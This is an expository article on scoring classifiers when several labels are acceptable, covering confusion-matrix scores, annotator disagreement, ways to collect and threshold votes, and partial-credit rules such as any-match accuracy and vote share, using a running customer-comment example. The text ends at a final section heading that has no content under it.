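# How to score a classifier when several outputs are acceptable

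## What accuracy, precision and recall count as an error

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, called labels. For example, it may mark an email as spam or pick the emotion a customer expresses in a comment. Evaluators measure its quality on a test set, a collection of inputs for which people called annotators have already recorded the right answer, or reference label. A score is a single number that summarizes how the classifier's outputs compare with the reference labels. The people who later receive those outputs are the classifier's users.

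The best-known scores are accuracy, precision, recall and F1. All four are hard scores, which give an output full credit if it matches the reference label and none if it does not. Hard scores suit a task such as reading digits. They work less well when informed people would often accept more than one output for the same input, because a sensible answer can then earn the same zero as an absurd one. An output that differs from the reference label may be an acceptable output, meaning one that informed people would accept. It may also be a near miss, which is wrong but close to an acceptable output in meaning or consequence. The term "plausible error" covers both. The usual remedy is partial credit, a value between 0 and 1 for a single output, but the right kind depends on what the hard score got wrong.

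### The counts behind the scores

All four scores come from the confusion matrix, a table with a row for each reference label and a column for each answer. Every test input adds one to a single cell, on the diagonal if the answer matches the reference label and off it if the answer is an error. Accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of inputs.

Precision and recall describe one label (or "class") at a time. For a label c, a true positive is an input with reference label c to which the classifier answers c. A false positive, or false alarm, is an input to which the classifier answers c although the reference label is something else. A false negative, or miss, is an input with reference label c to which the classifier gives another answer. With TP, FP and FN for the three counts:

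- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the classifier's c answers that match the reference label
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of inputs with reference label c that the classifier finds
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high

A task with many labels yields a score for each label, and evaluators combine them in one of two ways. Macro averaging takes the plain mean of the per-label scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Micro averaging adds up the counts for all labels and computes one score from the totals. Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that some papers use "macro F1" for the mean of the per-label F1 values and others for the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall, and that the two can differ by as much as 0.5.

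Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give a small example with 100 inputs and three labels:

| Reference label | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |

Accuracy and micro recall are both 80%. Recall for label C is only 10/20, or 50%, which lowers macro recall to 74.4%. The choice of average changes how much weight each label gets but not what counts as an error, because every formula takes its true positives from the diagonal of the confusion matrix.

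### One error, two entries

In a single-label task, each input has one reference label and the classifier gives it one answer. Each error therefore adds one false negative, for the reference label, and one false positive, for the label the classifier chose. The 20 errors in the table above produce 20 false negatives and 20 false positives.

Each error counts as one false positive and one false negative, so the totals of both equal the number of errors. Micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 therefore all equal 80/(80 + 20), which is the accuracy. Opitz proves this equality, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) states it as a theorem for all tasks of this type. Reporting micro F1 beside accuracy on a single-label task adds no information.

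Counting acceptable answers as errors can lower per-label scores and macro averages more than accuracy. Suppose that the six inputs with reference label C and answer B were ambiguous, and that informed people would have accepted B for all of them. Moving those six inputs to the diagonal of the confusion matrix raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, F1 for label C from 62.5% to 84.2%, F1 for label B from 78.1% to 86.2%, and macro F1 from 75.7% to 85.7%. The F1 scores rise because the six inputs no longer reduce recall for C and precision for B.

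Counting a wrong answer as both a false negative for the reference label and a false positive for the predicted label shows a developer which label the classifier misses and which it overuses. When the predicted label is also acceptable, both counts are mistaken.

### One comment and three systems

The rest of the argument uses one example. A customer writes, "Third time this week the delivery is late". Ten annotators each choose one emotion from a list of four, and the most frequent choice becomes the reference label. Systems A and B give a probability for each emotion and answer with the most probable one. System C gives only an answer.

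| | Annoyance | Anger | Disappointment | Joy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators (votes) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | reference label: annoyance |
| System A | .9 | .1 | 0 | 0 | annoyance |
| System B | .4 | .45 | .1 | .05 | anger |
| System C | – | – | – | – | joy |

Accuracy gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and 0. Precision and recall also count B's answer as an error, with a miss for annoyance and a false alarm for anger. They count C's answer as a miss for annoyance and a false alarm for joy. Yet three of the ten annotators gave the same answer as B, and none gave the same answer as C.

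Two steps discard this information. First, whoever builds the test set reduces ten votes to one label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) criticises this practice because it destroys the record of how people's judgements vary. Then scoring keeps only the largest of B's four probabilities, although annoyance was only .05 behind. The result is also fragile, because if two of the five people who chose annoyance had chosen anger, the reference label would be anger, and A and B would swap scores without any change in either system.

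### Four situations that look alike

Whether B's zero is unfair depends on why people disagree with the reference label. They could disagree for at least four reasons, any of which could produce the same ten votes.

Sometimes any one of several labels is acceptable. ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs with one reference label each, has many such cases. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) shows a photograph labelled "ox" that also contains a barn and a fence. If a system answers "barn", accuracy counts this as an error, even though the answer describes the picture correctly. According to *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), the choice of label in these cases depends more on quirks of the labelling procedure than on what the picture shows. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that accuracy dropped by more than 10% on photographs with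 several objects, for every model in the comparison. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* attributes up to 60% of model errors to missing labels for other correct answers.

Computing recall against a list of all the acceptable labels makes this problem worse. Suppose the task is to name one thing in a picture, and ox, barn and fence are all acceptable. A system that answers "ox" has done the task, but its recall is 1/3 because it found one label out of three. It could raise its recall only by giving answers that nobody needs. Recall for a single correct answer falls as the list grows, even though a longer list makes the task easier.

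Recall applies when several labels are correct and the system should give all of them. For example, a support team may want every emotion in a comment, because annoyance and disappointment can occur together. Precision is then the share of the system's labels that are in the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference set that the system gives. *Semantic F1 Scores* (Chochlakis, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the two ways to fail "over-prediction" and "under-coverage". Requiring the sets to be identical would be unfair, because a system that finds two emotions out of three would get zero. But full credit for one correct label would be too generous, because the system missed the others.

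*MMDM* (Shen, Zong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 5,448 questions for models that choose among listed options, includes questions to which several software tools are equally valid answers. A model passes such a question only if it ranks every valid tool above every invalid one, so a model that puts a valid tool first, an invalid one second and another valid tool third fails. This is the right result if someone wants a complete list of eligible tools, but the wrong one if a program will call the top tool and ignore the rest. Questions that required the complete set were also much harder. The best of the 28 models tested reached 36.81% on them, compared with 76.00% on questions with a single right option.

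In the third situation one label is right, but nobody can tell from the input which one it is. A blurred photograph shows either a cat or a dog, but not both. Shen and colleagues use the example of a tool call to an unreliable service that succeeds 70% of the time. Someone who knew this figure would answer "success" every time and still be wrong on three calls in ten. Scoring those three answers zero is unfair as a judgement of skill, but they are in fact wrong, unlike in the example of the ox and the barn. An evaluator who accepted both "success" and "failure" as correct would give every system full marks. Good systems differ from poor ones here in their probabilities, which accuracy ignores. A model that gives success a probability of .7 gets the same accuracy as one that gives it .99.

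Finally, the output may be wrong but close. Chochlakis and colleagues give the example of predicting "anger" for a text whose writer feels disgust, and they object that ordinary F1 counts this as a complete failure. Some loss of credit is fair, but it is unfair that "anger" loses as much as "joy" would.

Real test sets mix these situations. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one large image model made on a part of ImageNet for which experts had already listed several correct labels per picture. They judged that 298 were correct or unclear answers, or came from a faulty reference label. They classed 59.3% of the remaining 378 as minor, such as confusing two similar breeds of large white dog, and 40.7% as major, such as taking a lump of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that these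 severity ratings are the panel's opinion. Even with several labels accepted per picture, a hard score gives all 676 the same zero.

The delivery comment could belong to any of the four cases. Annoyance and anger may both be fair descriptions, so that either will do. The customer may feel both, in which case the system should name both. The customer may be in one definite state of mind that a short text does not reveal. Or annoyance may be the correct reading and anger an exaggeration of it. The votes alone are not enough to determine which case applies. An evaluator also has to consider what users will do with the answer and check separately which answers informed people accept.

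### When a hard score is right

Researchers often use accuracy out of habit. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common score for two-label classifiers at two of the conferences, ICML and FAccT, where more than half of the papers used it. Opitz read 42 overview papers of shared tasks, which are public competitions in language processing, and found that 73.8% either didn't justify their choice of score or gave only a stock phrase such as "as is standard".

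A hard score is still the right choice when every mistake is equally serious. *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* explains that error rate, which is 1 minus accuracy, results from assigning a penalty of 0 to a match and 1 to every possible mistake. Equal penalties suit the digits of an account number, because any wrong digit misdirects the payment, even one that looks like the correct digit. In criminal sentencing, one of the examples Flores and colleagues use, equal penalties would be wrong because they treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally serious.

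Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, offer two tests. The first, objectivity, is whether each input has a true answer that does not depend on who is judging. The second, equanimity, is whether a mistake does the same harm in an obvious case as in a borderline one. A tumour is present or absent, and missing it harms the patient equally whether it was easy or hard to see, so both conditions hold and the classifier should be scored against the true answers, which a biopsy can supply. The hospital may need to score the same classifier differently on the same scans, because missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught carries a greater legal risk than missing one that 60% would have caught.

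There is no good solution when both conditions hold but the true answers are unavailable. Evaluators then have to use annotators' votes, and Resnick and colleagues prove that no finite number of annotators guarantees the score that the true answers would have given. They consider this combination uncommon because an answer nobody can ever check is usually a matter of opinion.

Researchers can also measure how much a hard score distorts a particular result. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) argue that if annotators split 6–4 on whether an online comment is toxic, either answer is defensible, while an error against a 10–0 vote is a clear failure. They weighted each error by how strongly the annotators agreed. One model with an error rate of 5.3% on toxic comments had a weighted error of only 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on comments that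 people also disagreed about. In a task that involved telling wild from cultivated plants in photographs, the two figures were 11.7% and 10.4%, so the ordinary error rate was a fair summary. This second comparison is less secure because its weights came from an AI model's ratings rather than human votes.

The delivery comment fails both of Resnick and colleagues' tests. Unless someone asks the customer, there is no true answer to check against, and some mistakes do more harm than others. A company that reads the comment as anger will probably apologise, just as it would for annoyance, but one that reads it as joy may send a thank-you note.

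## Finding out which outputs people accept

To learn whether "anger" is an acceptable answer for the delivery comment, an evaluator has to ask people. That takes five steps: collecting several labels for each input, checking the systems' own outputs, telling real differences of opinion from careless labeling, deciding how many annotators to hire, and turning their votes into a set of acceptable labels. The evaluator's choices in these steps can change a system's score by more than the difference between two competing systems' scores.

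### One label, or every label that fits

Many test sets use forced choice, in which each annotator must pick exactly one label. The ten people who read the delivery comment labeled it this way. Their 5–3–2 split shows how many people put each label first, but not which other labels each person would have accepted.

Imagine two groups of ten. In the first, everybody thinks that only one emotion fits. In the second, most people find both annoyance and anger fair, and a few would accept disappointment too, but each has to settle on one. Both groups could return the same forced-choice votes. They would differ only if the evaluator asked them to select every label that fits:

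| Votes out of 10 | Annoyance | Anger | Disappointment | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, either group | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| "Select all that fit", first group | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| "Select all that fit", second group | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Seven people in the first group reject "anger" as an answer, compared with two in the second. System B's answer is therefore much easier to defend if the annotators resemble the second group.

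Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term rating indeterminacy for cases in which one person finds several ratings reasonable. They studied language models that grade the outputs of other AI systems, and the human ratings that developers use to check such graders. In their model, each rater has a response set, which contains all the answers that the rater finds reasonable, and forced choice makes the rater pick one member of it. For a yes/no question, this gives

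share of "yes" votes = θ(only yes) + f × θ(both)

where θ is the fraction of raters with that response set and f is the probability that a rater who accepts both answers will pick "yes". Suppose that 35% of raters accept only "yes", 35% accept only "no", 30% accept both, and f is one half. The votes then split 50–50. They would split the same way if nobody accepted both answers and the raters were evenly divided. Yet 65% of the raters accept "yes" in the first case and only 50% in the second, and hiring more raters would not help to tell the cases apart.

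Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under this model, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task offers a separate option for every possible set. For a yes/no question, adding a "maybe" option is enough if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Four emotions can form 15 possible sets, so asking raters to "select all that fit" is more practical.

The practical effect of forced choice is less certain. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a grader by its agreement with forced-choice ratings could yield one that performed up to 31% worse than the grader chosen using response sets. In a task about toxic comments, the best grader by response sets came second from last by forced choice. But the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate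 the human response sets, basing the range of plausible values on the behaviour of the language models. The loss of information follows from the proof, but the 31% figure depends on how closely people resemble those simulations.

In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026), annotators read Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and marked up to three of eight emotions for each sentence. The two most active annotators chose the same main emotion 42% of the time and shared at least one emotion 62% of the time. Part of that increase is due to chance, since two people who each picked two of the eight emotions at random would share at least one 46% of the time. Counting the votes for each label separately is therefore safer than reporting "any overlap".

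Asking people to select all the outputs that fit takes more effort per input than asking them to pick one. An evaluator who already has a large forced-choice dataset can ask both questions on a small part of it and estimate how people pick one output when several fit. In the simulations, 100 inputs with both kinds of rating were enough to choose a grader almost as well as with response sets for every input.

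### Asking people about a system's answer

An annotator can consider four emotions for each comment, but not all 1,000 ImageNet labels for each image. Some evaluators of image classifiers therefore ran the classifier first and then asked people whether its answer fitted.

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, collected every test picture on which a classifier's answer differed from the reference label. They showed each picture to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked, "Is class C relevant for this image", where C was the classifier's answer. If at least four of the five said yes, Stock and Cisse counted the answer as correct and recomputed the error rate:

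| Classifier | Error against the reference label | Error after the human check |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.39% | 17.93% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.53% | 14.37% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.85% | 10.87% |
| ResNet-101 | 22.69% | 9.47% |

The four classifiers stayed in the same order, but the gap between the best two grew from 0.16 to 1.40 percentage points. Stock and Cisse hired only workers with a record of good work and checked more than 500 questions by hand. They judged that answers with four or more yes votes were almost never wrong.

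The corrected error rates are probably still too low, for two reasons. Stock and Cisse reviewed only the apparent errors, so the check could remove errors but not add any, and an answer that matched a faulty reference label still counted as correct. The question is also leading. Someone asked whether a small dog is a Scotch terrier may well say yes, and might have said yes to "Toy terrier" too.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* measured which labels annotators accept when they judge one label at a time, using 10,000 ImageNet pictures. For nearly 40% of the pictures, they accepted some other label at least as often as the reference label. Even when they saw only one object in a picture, they often accepted as many as ten labels.

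The researchers therefore used the yes/no question only to shorten the list of candidates. They started with the top five answers of ten classifiers plus the reference label, about 14 candidates per picture, and kept the few that annotators accepted most often. New annotators then saw these candidates side by side, chose one label for each distinct object and named the main object. They accepted far fewer labels than annotators had with the yes/no question.

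Allowing only one label per object also helps show whether two labels are competing names for one object or correct names for two, which plain votes leave unclear. Suppose one annotator chooses "Scotch terrier" and "soccer ball" while another chooses "Toy terrier" and "soccer ball". The two terrier labels must be competing names for one dog, and the ball is a second object. More than a fifth of the pictures contained at least two objects with ImageNet labels. In nearly a third of those, most annotators named a main object that was not the reference label.

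*Are we done with ImageNet?* extended the idea to all 50,000 pictures used to test ImageNet classifiers. Five computer-vision experts first labelled 256 pictures as a standard. From a pool of 19 classifiers, the researchers then chose six whose proposed labels together covered 97.1% of those the experts had accepted. Where the classifiers all agreed with the reference label, the researchers kept it without review, which left 24,889 pictures to check. Five annotators judged each of these, seeing up to eight candidate labels at a time. They answered yes or no only if they were 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise.

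The resulting set, ReaL ("reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The researchers discarded the other 3,163 pictures because none of their labels survived. The shortcut for unanimous classifiers saved half the work, but it also preserved any mistake in the reference labels that all the classifiers had learned.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues later relabelled the same 50,000 pictures with seven annotators they had trained themselves. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found no valid label for 3.8% of the pictures. They found several valid labels for 33.3%, compared with 14.9% in ReaL and between 11.0% and 21.6% in three other relabelling efforts. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), earlier efforts also proposed conflicting corrections for some pictures.

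Part of the spread in annotators' labels comes from the instructions. Volkov and colleagues first told annotators to label every visible object, so the result depended on how hard each person looked. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from context. They then changed the rule to ask for objects that stand out at first view. An evaluator who publishes a list of acceptable labels should also publish the instructions annotators followed.

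The new labels raised the accuracy of some systems far more than others. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that also reads images, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose from 91.33% to 91.38%. A classifier trained on ImageNet can learn the quirks of its labels, so removing those quirks raises its score less.

### The pull of a suggested answer

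Showing people a system's answer may also change what they think. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccines and health in New York and marked which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if three of them chose it. Some annotators worked unaided. Others saw themes suggested by the language model GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text with a note that the suggestions came from AI, or as highlighted buttons.

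Without help, the annotators' labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. With GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was 81–87%, depending on the format. GPT-4's F1 score rose from .47 against the unaided labels to .79 against the labels made with suggestions, although its answers were the same in both comparisons. The suggestions did not save any time.

Each group of annotators seems to have moved towards the model whose suggestions it saw. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test with suggestions from another model, Llama, and its score rose in the same way, from .44 to .79, although the two models agreed with each other only at .62. If the suggestions had only reminded people of themes they had overlooked, both groups should have arrived at much the same labels. Reminders may still explain some of the effect, because a list of 20 themes is easy to skim. The participants were crowd workers, and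 experts may be harder to sway.

One way to limit the influence of automatic labels on annotators is to collect the human labels first. In *RITE* (2026), a test of how AI shopping agents cope with faulty tools, three annotators labelled each run blind, and the researchers locked those labels before showing the automatic ones. The researchers then asked the annotators whether they agreed with the automatic labels, but treated the blind labels as the main evidence.

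If a blind stage for everything would cost too much, a small blind sample can show how large the bias is. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled objects in four collections of photographs, showing annotators a proposed label for each object. For a small sample, they left the proposal out and compared the results. Showing a proposed label clearly raised its share of the votes in some collections, including for kitchen objects, but had little or no effect in a collection of street scenes. A statistical correction removed up to about half of the bias.

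For the delivery comment, the evaluator could show new annotators all four emotions in random order, without saying which system gave each answer. If several of them accept "joy", something is wrong with the question or with the annotators.

### Real disagreement and careless work

Some votes for unusual labels come from people who misread the task or stopped trying. An evaluator who keeps too many of these votes will accept nonsense labels, but filtering too strictly also discards legitimate minority views.

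Attention checks are the usual filter for careless annotators. Schroeder and colleagues built theirs from a trial round in which 15 people labelled the New York excerpts, keeping only questions on which 13 or 14 of the 15 agreed. Each annotator then answered two of these questions among 20 ordinary ones, and the failure rate was 11.6%. Checks need to be clear cases because ambiguous ones would exclude people for defensible readings. If the delivery comment were a check with "annoyance" as the right answer, half of the original annotators would fail it. The checks also did not detect annotators' pull towards the AI's suggestions, since the failure rate did not change significantly when annotators saw them.

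The Hemingway study had three annotators, and one of them labelled only 184 of 1,677 sentences. Ohman and Koufakou concluded that this annotator had not engaged with the task, and treated the blanks as missing data. A stricter idea of what counts as emotion might have explained the blanks, but the sentences the annotator did label were not the ones with the strongest emotional content. The annotator had also left similar gaps in other tasks.

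Whether a blank counts as "no emotion" or as missing data has a large effect. Agreement between this annotator and the other two, measured as an F1 score averaged over the emotions, was about .08 when blanks counted as "no emotion" and .38–.40 on the sentences the annotator labeled. The choice also changes the vote share, the fraction of annotators who chose a given label for an input. If two people mark "fear" and the third leaves a blank, the vote share of fear is 100% when the blank is missing data and 67% when it is a "no".

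Experts help when an input has a correct label that lay people cannot recognize. One ImageNet picture is labeled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical to non-experts. Volkov and colleagues settled the question by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A hundred more lay people would probably have made the same mistake. For the tone of a customer's comment, someone who handles complaints every day is the closest equivalent to an expert and may know better than a random crowd which readings are reasonable.

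Repeat labelling helps to show whether a split is stable. Penquitt and colleagues asked at least 11 annotators about each object, then 11 more about the ambiguous ones. If both groups split the same way, the split is less likely to be due to chance or a few careless annotators. Once their guidelines had settled, Volkov and colleagues had annotators revisit pictures they had already labelled. They also cite an earlier test on difficult pictures where GPT-4o disagreed with the human labels. The annotators adopted or added the model's answer in about half of the cases and kept their own in the rest. Even trained annotators overlook a lot, though the model's answer may have swayed some of them.

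A statistical method can also weigh the votes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* used one by Dawid and Skene, which infers each annotator's error rate from the pattern of agreement. It worked better than a simple majority vote, which reached 90.8% precision but only 71.8% recall against the experts' labels. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every question has one true answer, which is reasonable for "Is there a barn in this picture?" but not for "Which emotion does this comment express?" Kohli (2026) points out in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* that such methods erase the spread of opinion that some scores need.

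### How many annotators

An input's judgement distribution, also called a soft label, is the share of votes each label gets. Five or ten votes give only a rough estimate of it. If 30% of all potential annotators would choose "anger", the standard error of the share observed with n annotators is √(0.3 × 0.7 / n), which is about 14 percentage points for ten annotators, 6 for fifty and 5 for a hundred.

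Whether that is good enough depends on the score. Kohli used ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 sentence pairs in which 100 annotators had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained a language model to predict the vote shares, with votes from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 annotators per pair, and tested it on pairs that it had not seen. One score, KL divergence, measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the human vote shares. The other, entropy correlation, measured whether the model was least certain about the pairs on which people disagreed most. The table gives the share of the possible improvement at each size, where 0% means training on the majority label alone and 100% means training on all 100 votes:

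| Annotators per input | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Ten annotators came close to the limit on KL divergence, while entropy correlation needed 20 to 50. According to Kohli, this is because KL divergence depends mostly on the leading label's share of the votes, which a few people can estimate well. Entropy, the measure of disagreement, also depends on the smaller shares, which take more votes to estimate. The same pattern appeared in 990 conversations that annotators had judged safe or unsafe, where three annotators gave 90% of the improvement on KL divergence and 62% on entropy correlation.

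These figures describe the votes needed to train a model. Kohli always tested against all 100 votes, so they do not directly show how many annotators a test set needs. Kohli also measured how well the disagreement among a few annotators correlates with the disagreement among all 100, which is more relevant to test sets. The correlation was only .44 for 3 annotators, compared with .74 for 10 and .85 for 20. A test set with three votes per input is therefore a poor guide to which inputs are contentious. Kohli expects the general pattern to carry over to other tasks, but not the exact numbers, and did not examine whether a fixed budget is better spent on more inputs or on more votes for each. Collecting extra votes only for ambiguous cases, as Penquitt and colleagues do, is a sensible compromise.

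### From votes to an acceptable set

Some scores use the vote shares as they are. Others need a list of acceptable labels, so that any answer on the list can earn credit. The usual way to get one is a cut-off: a label is acceptable if its vote share is at least τ. For the delivery comment, the list shrinks as τ rises:

| Cut-off τ | Acceptable labels |
|---|---|
| 20% | annoyance, anger, disappointment |
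| 30% | annoyance, anger |
| 40% | annoyance |

System B's "anger" is acceptable at 20% and 30% and wrong at 40%. A system that answered "disappointment" would be right only at 20%.

The choice of threshold matters in real data too. In the study by Stock and Cisse, all five workers accepted 39.76% of ResNet-101's apparent errors. If the rule had required five votes out of five instead of four, the corrected error rate would have been about 13.7% instead of 9.47%, a difference far larger than the gap between ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161. The loosest rule, which Ohman and Koufakou used for one version of their data, accepts any label with at least one vote. It keeps minority readings, but with ten annotators a single mistaken click on "joy" would make system C's answer acceptable.

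Chance also affects whether labels near the cut-off are accepted. Suppose that 20% of all potential annotators would choose "disappointment" and that the cut-off is 30%. With ten annotators, the label would get three or more votes about 32% of the time. With fifty, it would reach the cut-off only about 6% of the time. Adding annotators does not make the result more reliable for a label whose true share equals the cut-off, so evaluators should check whether their conclusions hold with a slightly higher and a slightly lower cut-off.

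A cut-off means different things for the two ways of asking. Forced-choice shares must add up to 100%, so they depend on how many similar labels are on the list. If the list also included "irritation", the five votes for annoyance might split 3–2, and a cut-off of 30% would exclude one of two words for nearly the same feeling. "Select all that fit" avoids this because annotators can choose both labels. A cut-off of 50% then means that at least half of the annotators would accept the answer. In the second of the two imaginary groups, annoyance (nine votes) and anger (eight) meet that cut-off, but disappointment (four) does not.

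The cut-off can reasonably be based on expert judgement of a sample or on what users will do with the answers. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, the researchers chose a balance of precision and recall by comparing the resulting labels with the experts' labels. Guerdan and colleagues illustrate the second approach with a content moderator who wants to remove a comment if it is toxic on any reasonable reading, which calls for a low cut-off on "toxic". Similarly, a company that sends an apology for either annoyance or anger can accept both labels, but it may want a higher cut-off before a comment goes to a manager as "anger". The same votes can serve both purposes if whoever built the test set published the individual votes as well as the finished list.

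## Giving credit for any acceptable answer

Once an evaluator has a list of acceptable labels for each input, the simplest score gives full credit to any answer on the list. Other rules give more credit to labels that received more votes. Both approaches suit a system that returns one label. A system that may return several needs a different kind of score, because otherwise it could get full credit every time by returning every label.

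### Full credit for any label on the list

Any-match accuracy is the share of inputs for which the system's answer is an acceptable label:

any-match accuracy = (1/N) × Σ [ŷᵢ ∈ Aᵢ]

N is the number of inputs, ŷᵢ is the answer to input i, and Aᵢ is the list of acceptable labels for that input. The square bracket equals 1 if the answer is on the list and 0 otherwise. If every list holds only the reference label, the score equals ordinary accuracy. *Are we done with ImageNet?* introduced the score for ImageNet under the name ReaL accuracy, and *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) uses it alongside ordinary accuracy.

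With a cut-off of 20%, annoyance, anger and disappointment are all acceptable for the delivery comment. Systems A and B therefore score 1, and system C, which answered "joy", scores 0.

Any-match accuracy also removes an advantage that ordinary accuracy gives to systems that have learned the quirks of a test set. If a picture shows two objects, an ideal system that names one of them at random matches the single reference label only half the time, but it scores 100% under any-match accuracy. On ImageNet classes that often appear together, *Are we done with ImageNet?* found that the best models beat such an ideal system on ordinary accuracy, presumably because they had learned such quirks.

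Evaluators still have to decide how to score synonyms and inputs with no acceptable label. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) handles synonyms with a list of interchangeable pairs, so that "laptop" is correct wherever "notebook computer" is. It counts every answer as correct for a picture with no valid label, whereas evaluation with the ReaL labels excludes such pictures. If 3.8% of the pictures have no valid label, as Volkov and colleagues found for ImageNet, a system that is right on 80% of the others scores 80.8% when those pictures count as correct and 80% when they are excluded.

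Volkov and colleagues found that accuracy stayed broadly stable as the number of acceptable labels per picture rose. A longer list of labels makes a lucky guess more likely, but pictures with many labels also tend to be harder to recognise because they show complex scenes full of small objects. These two effects offset each other.

The score also treats all the labels on a list as equally good. For the photograph of an ox in front of a barn and a fence, "fence" scores as high as "ox". This is too generous if users want to know what a picture is mainly about. Volkov and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version, in which annotators mark the dominant objects in each picture and an answer is correct only if it names one of them.

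### Labels that nearly always fit

A system can get a high any-match accuracy without being useful if the list of labels includes a vague one. Suppose the delivery company adds "unhappy" to its four emotions and asks annotators to select every label that fits. Most annotators would select "unhappy" for nearly every complaint. A system that always answered "unhappy" might score 95%, even though the company would learn nothing from its answers. A system that tries to tell annoyance from anger and succeeds 85% of the time would score lower.

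An easy check is to score, for each label, a dummy system that gives that label to every input. If a dummy scores close to the real systems, the evaluator can remove the vague label or accept it only where nothing more specific fits. Forced-choice votes may also help, because annotators who can pick only one label will often prefer the more informative one.

### Credit in proportion to the votes

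An evaluator can score each answer by its share of the annotators' votes, with no cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable labels. For the delivery comment, "annoyance" scores .5, "anger" .3 and "joy" 0. This score is the probability that the answer matches the vote of an annotator picked at random. A single mistaken vote for "joy" would give system C only .1.

*Ask Your Neurons* (2016), a study of systems that answer questions about pictures, defines both kinds of credit. Its "average consensus" compares the system's answer with each person's answer and averages the scores, which favours mainstream answers. Its "min consensus" takes the best match with any one person's answer. If only identical answers count as matches, average consensus equals vote share, and min consensus equals any-match accuracy with a cut-off of one vote.

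With vote share, no answer to the delivery comment can score more than .5, so even a system that always gives the most popular label will average well below 1. The average depends on how much the annotators disagree as well as on how good the system is, so it is hard to interpret unless the highest possible average is reported with it.

Relative credit removes the ceiling by dividing the votes for the system's answer by the votes for the most popular answer:

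relative credit = votes for the answer / votes for the most-voted label

"Annoyance" now earns 5/5 = 1, "anger" 3/5 = .6 and "joy" 0. In *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018) proposed this rule for questions about pictures. Medical schools use the same formula in script concordance tests, in which examinees judge on a five-point scale how a new finding changes a diagnosis. In an example from *Script Concordance Tests*, 15 doctors on a panel choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. These answers earn 1, .13 and about .07, and the two options nobody chose earn nothing.

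Partial credit of this kind might let examinees collect points by guessing. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, calculated what a random guesser would have scored on three published tests. That score was two standard deviations below the real examinees' average.

Relative credit and vote share always rank the answers to a single input in the same order, but they can rank two systems differently over a whole test set. Suppose a test set has only two inputs, the delivery comment and a comment that all ten annotators call joyful. One system gives the most popular label for the delivery comment and a label with no votes for the joyful one, and another system does the reverse. Both average .5 on relative credit. On vote share, the first averages .25 and the second .5, because the highest possible score is .5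 for the delivery comment and 1 for the joyful one. Vote share is the better choice for an evaluator who thinks that mistakes on clear cases are worse than mistakes on contentious ones.

Relative credit also breaks down when annotators hardly agree. If ten people give ten different answers, every answer ties for most popular and earns full credit, even one from a careless annotator. Jolly and colleagues therefore multiply the credit by a measure of how far the annotators agree, which is 1 when they are unanimous and 0 when every answer is different. On VizWiz, a collection of questions from blind people about their photographs, this lowered a system's average from .444 to .207. The agreement measure depends only on the annotators, so no improvement to the system could recover the lost credit.

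### The consensus rule for questions about pictures

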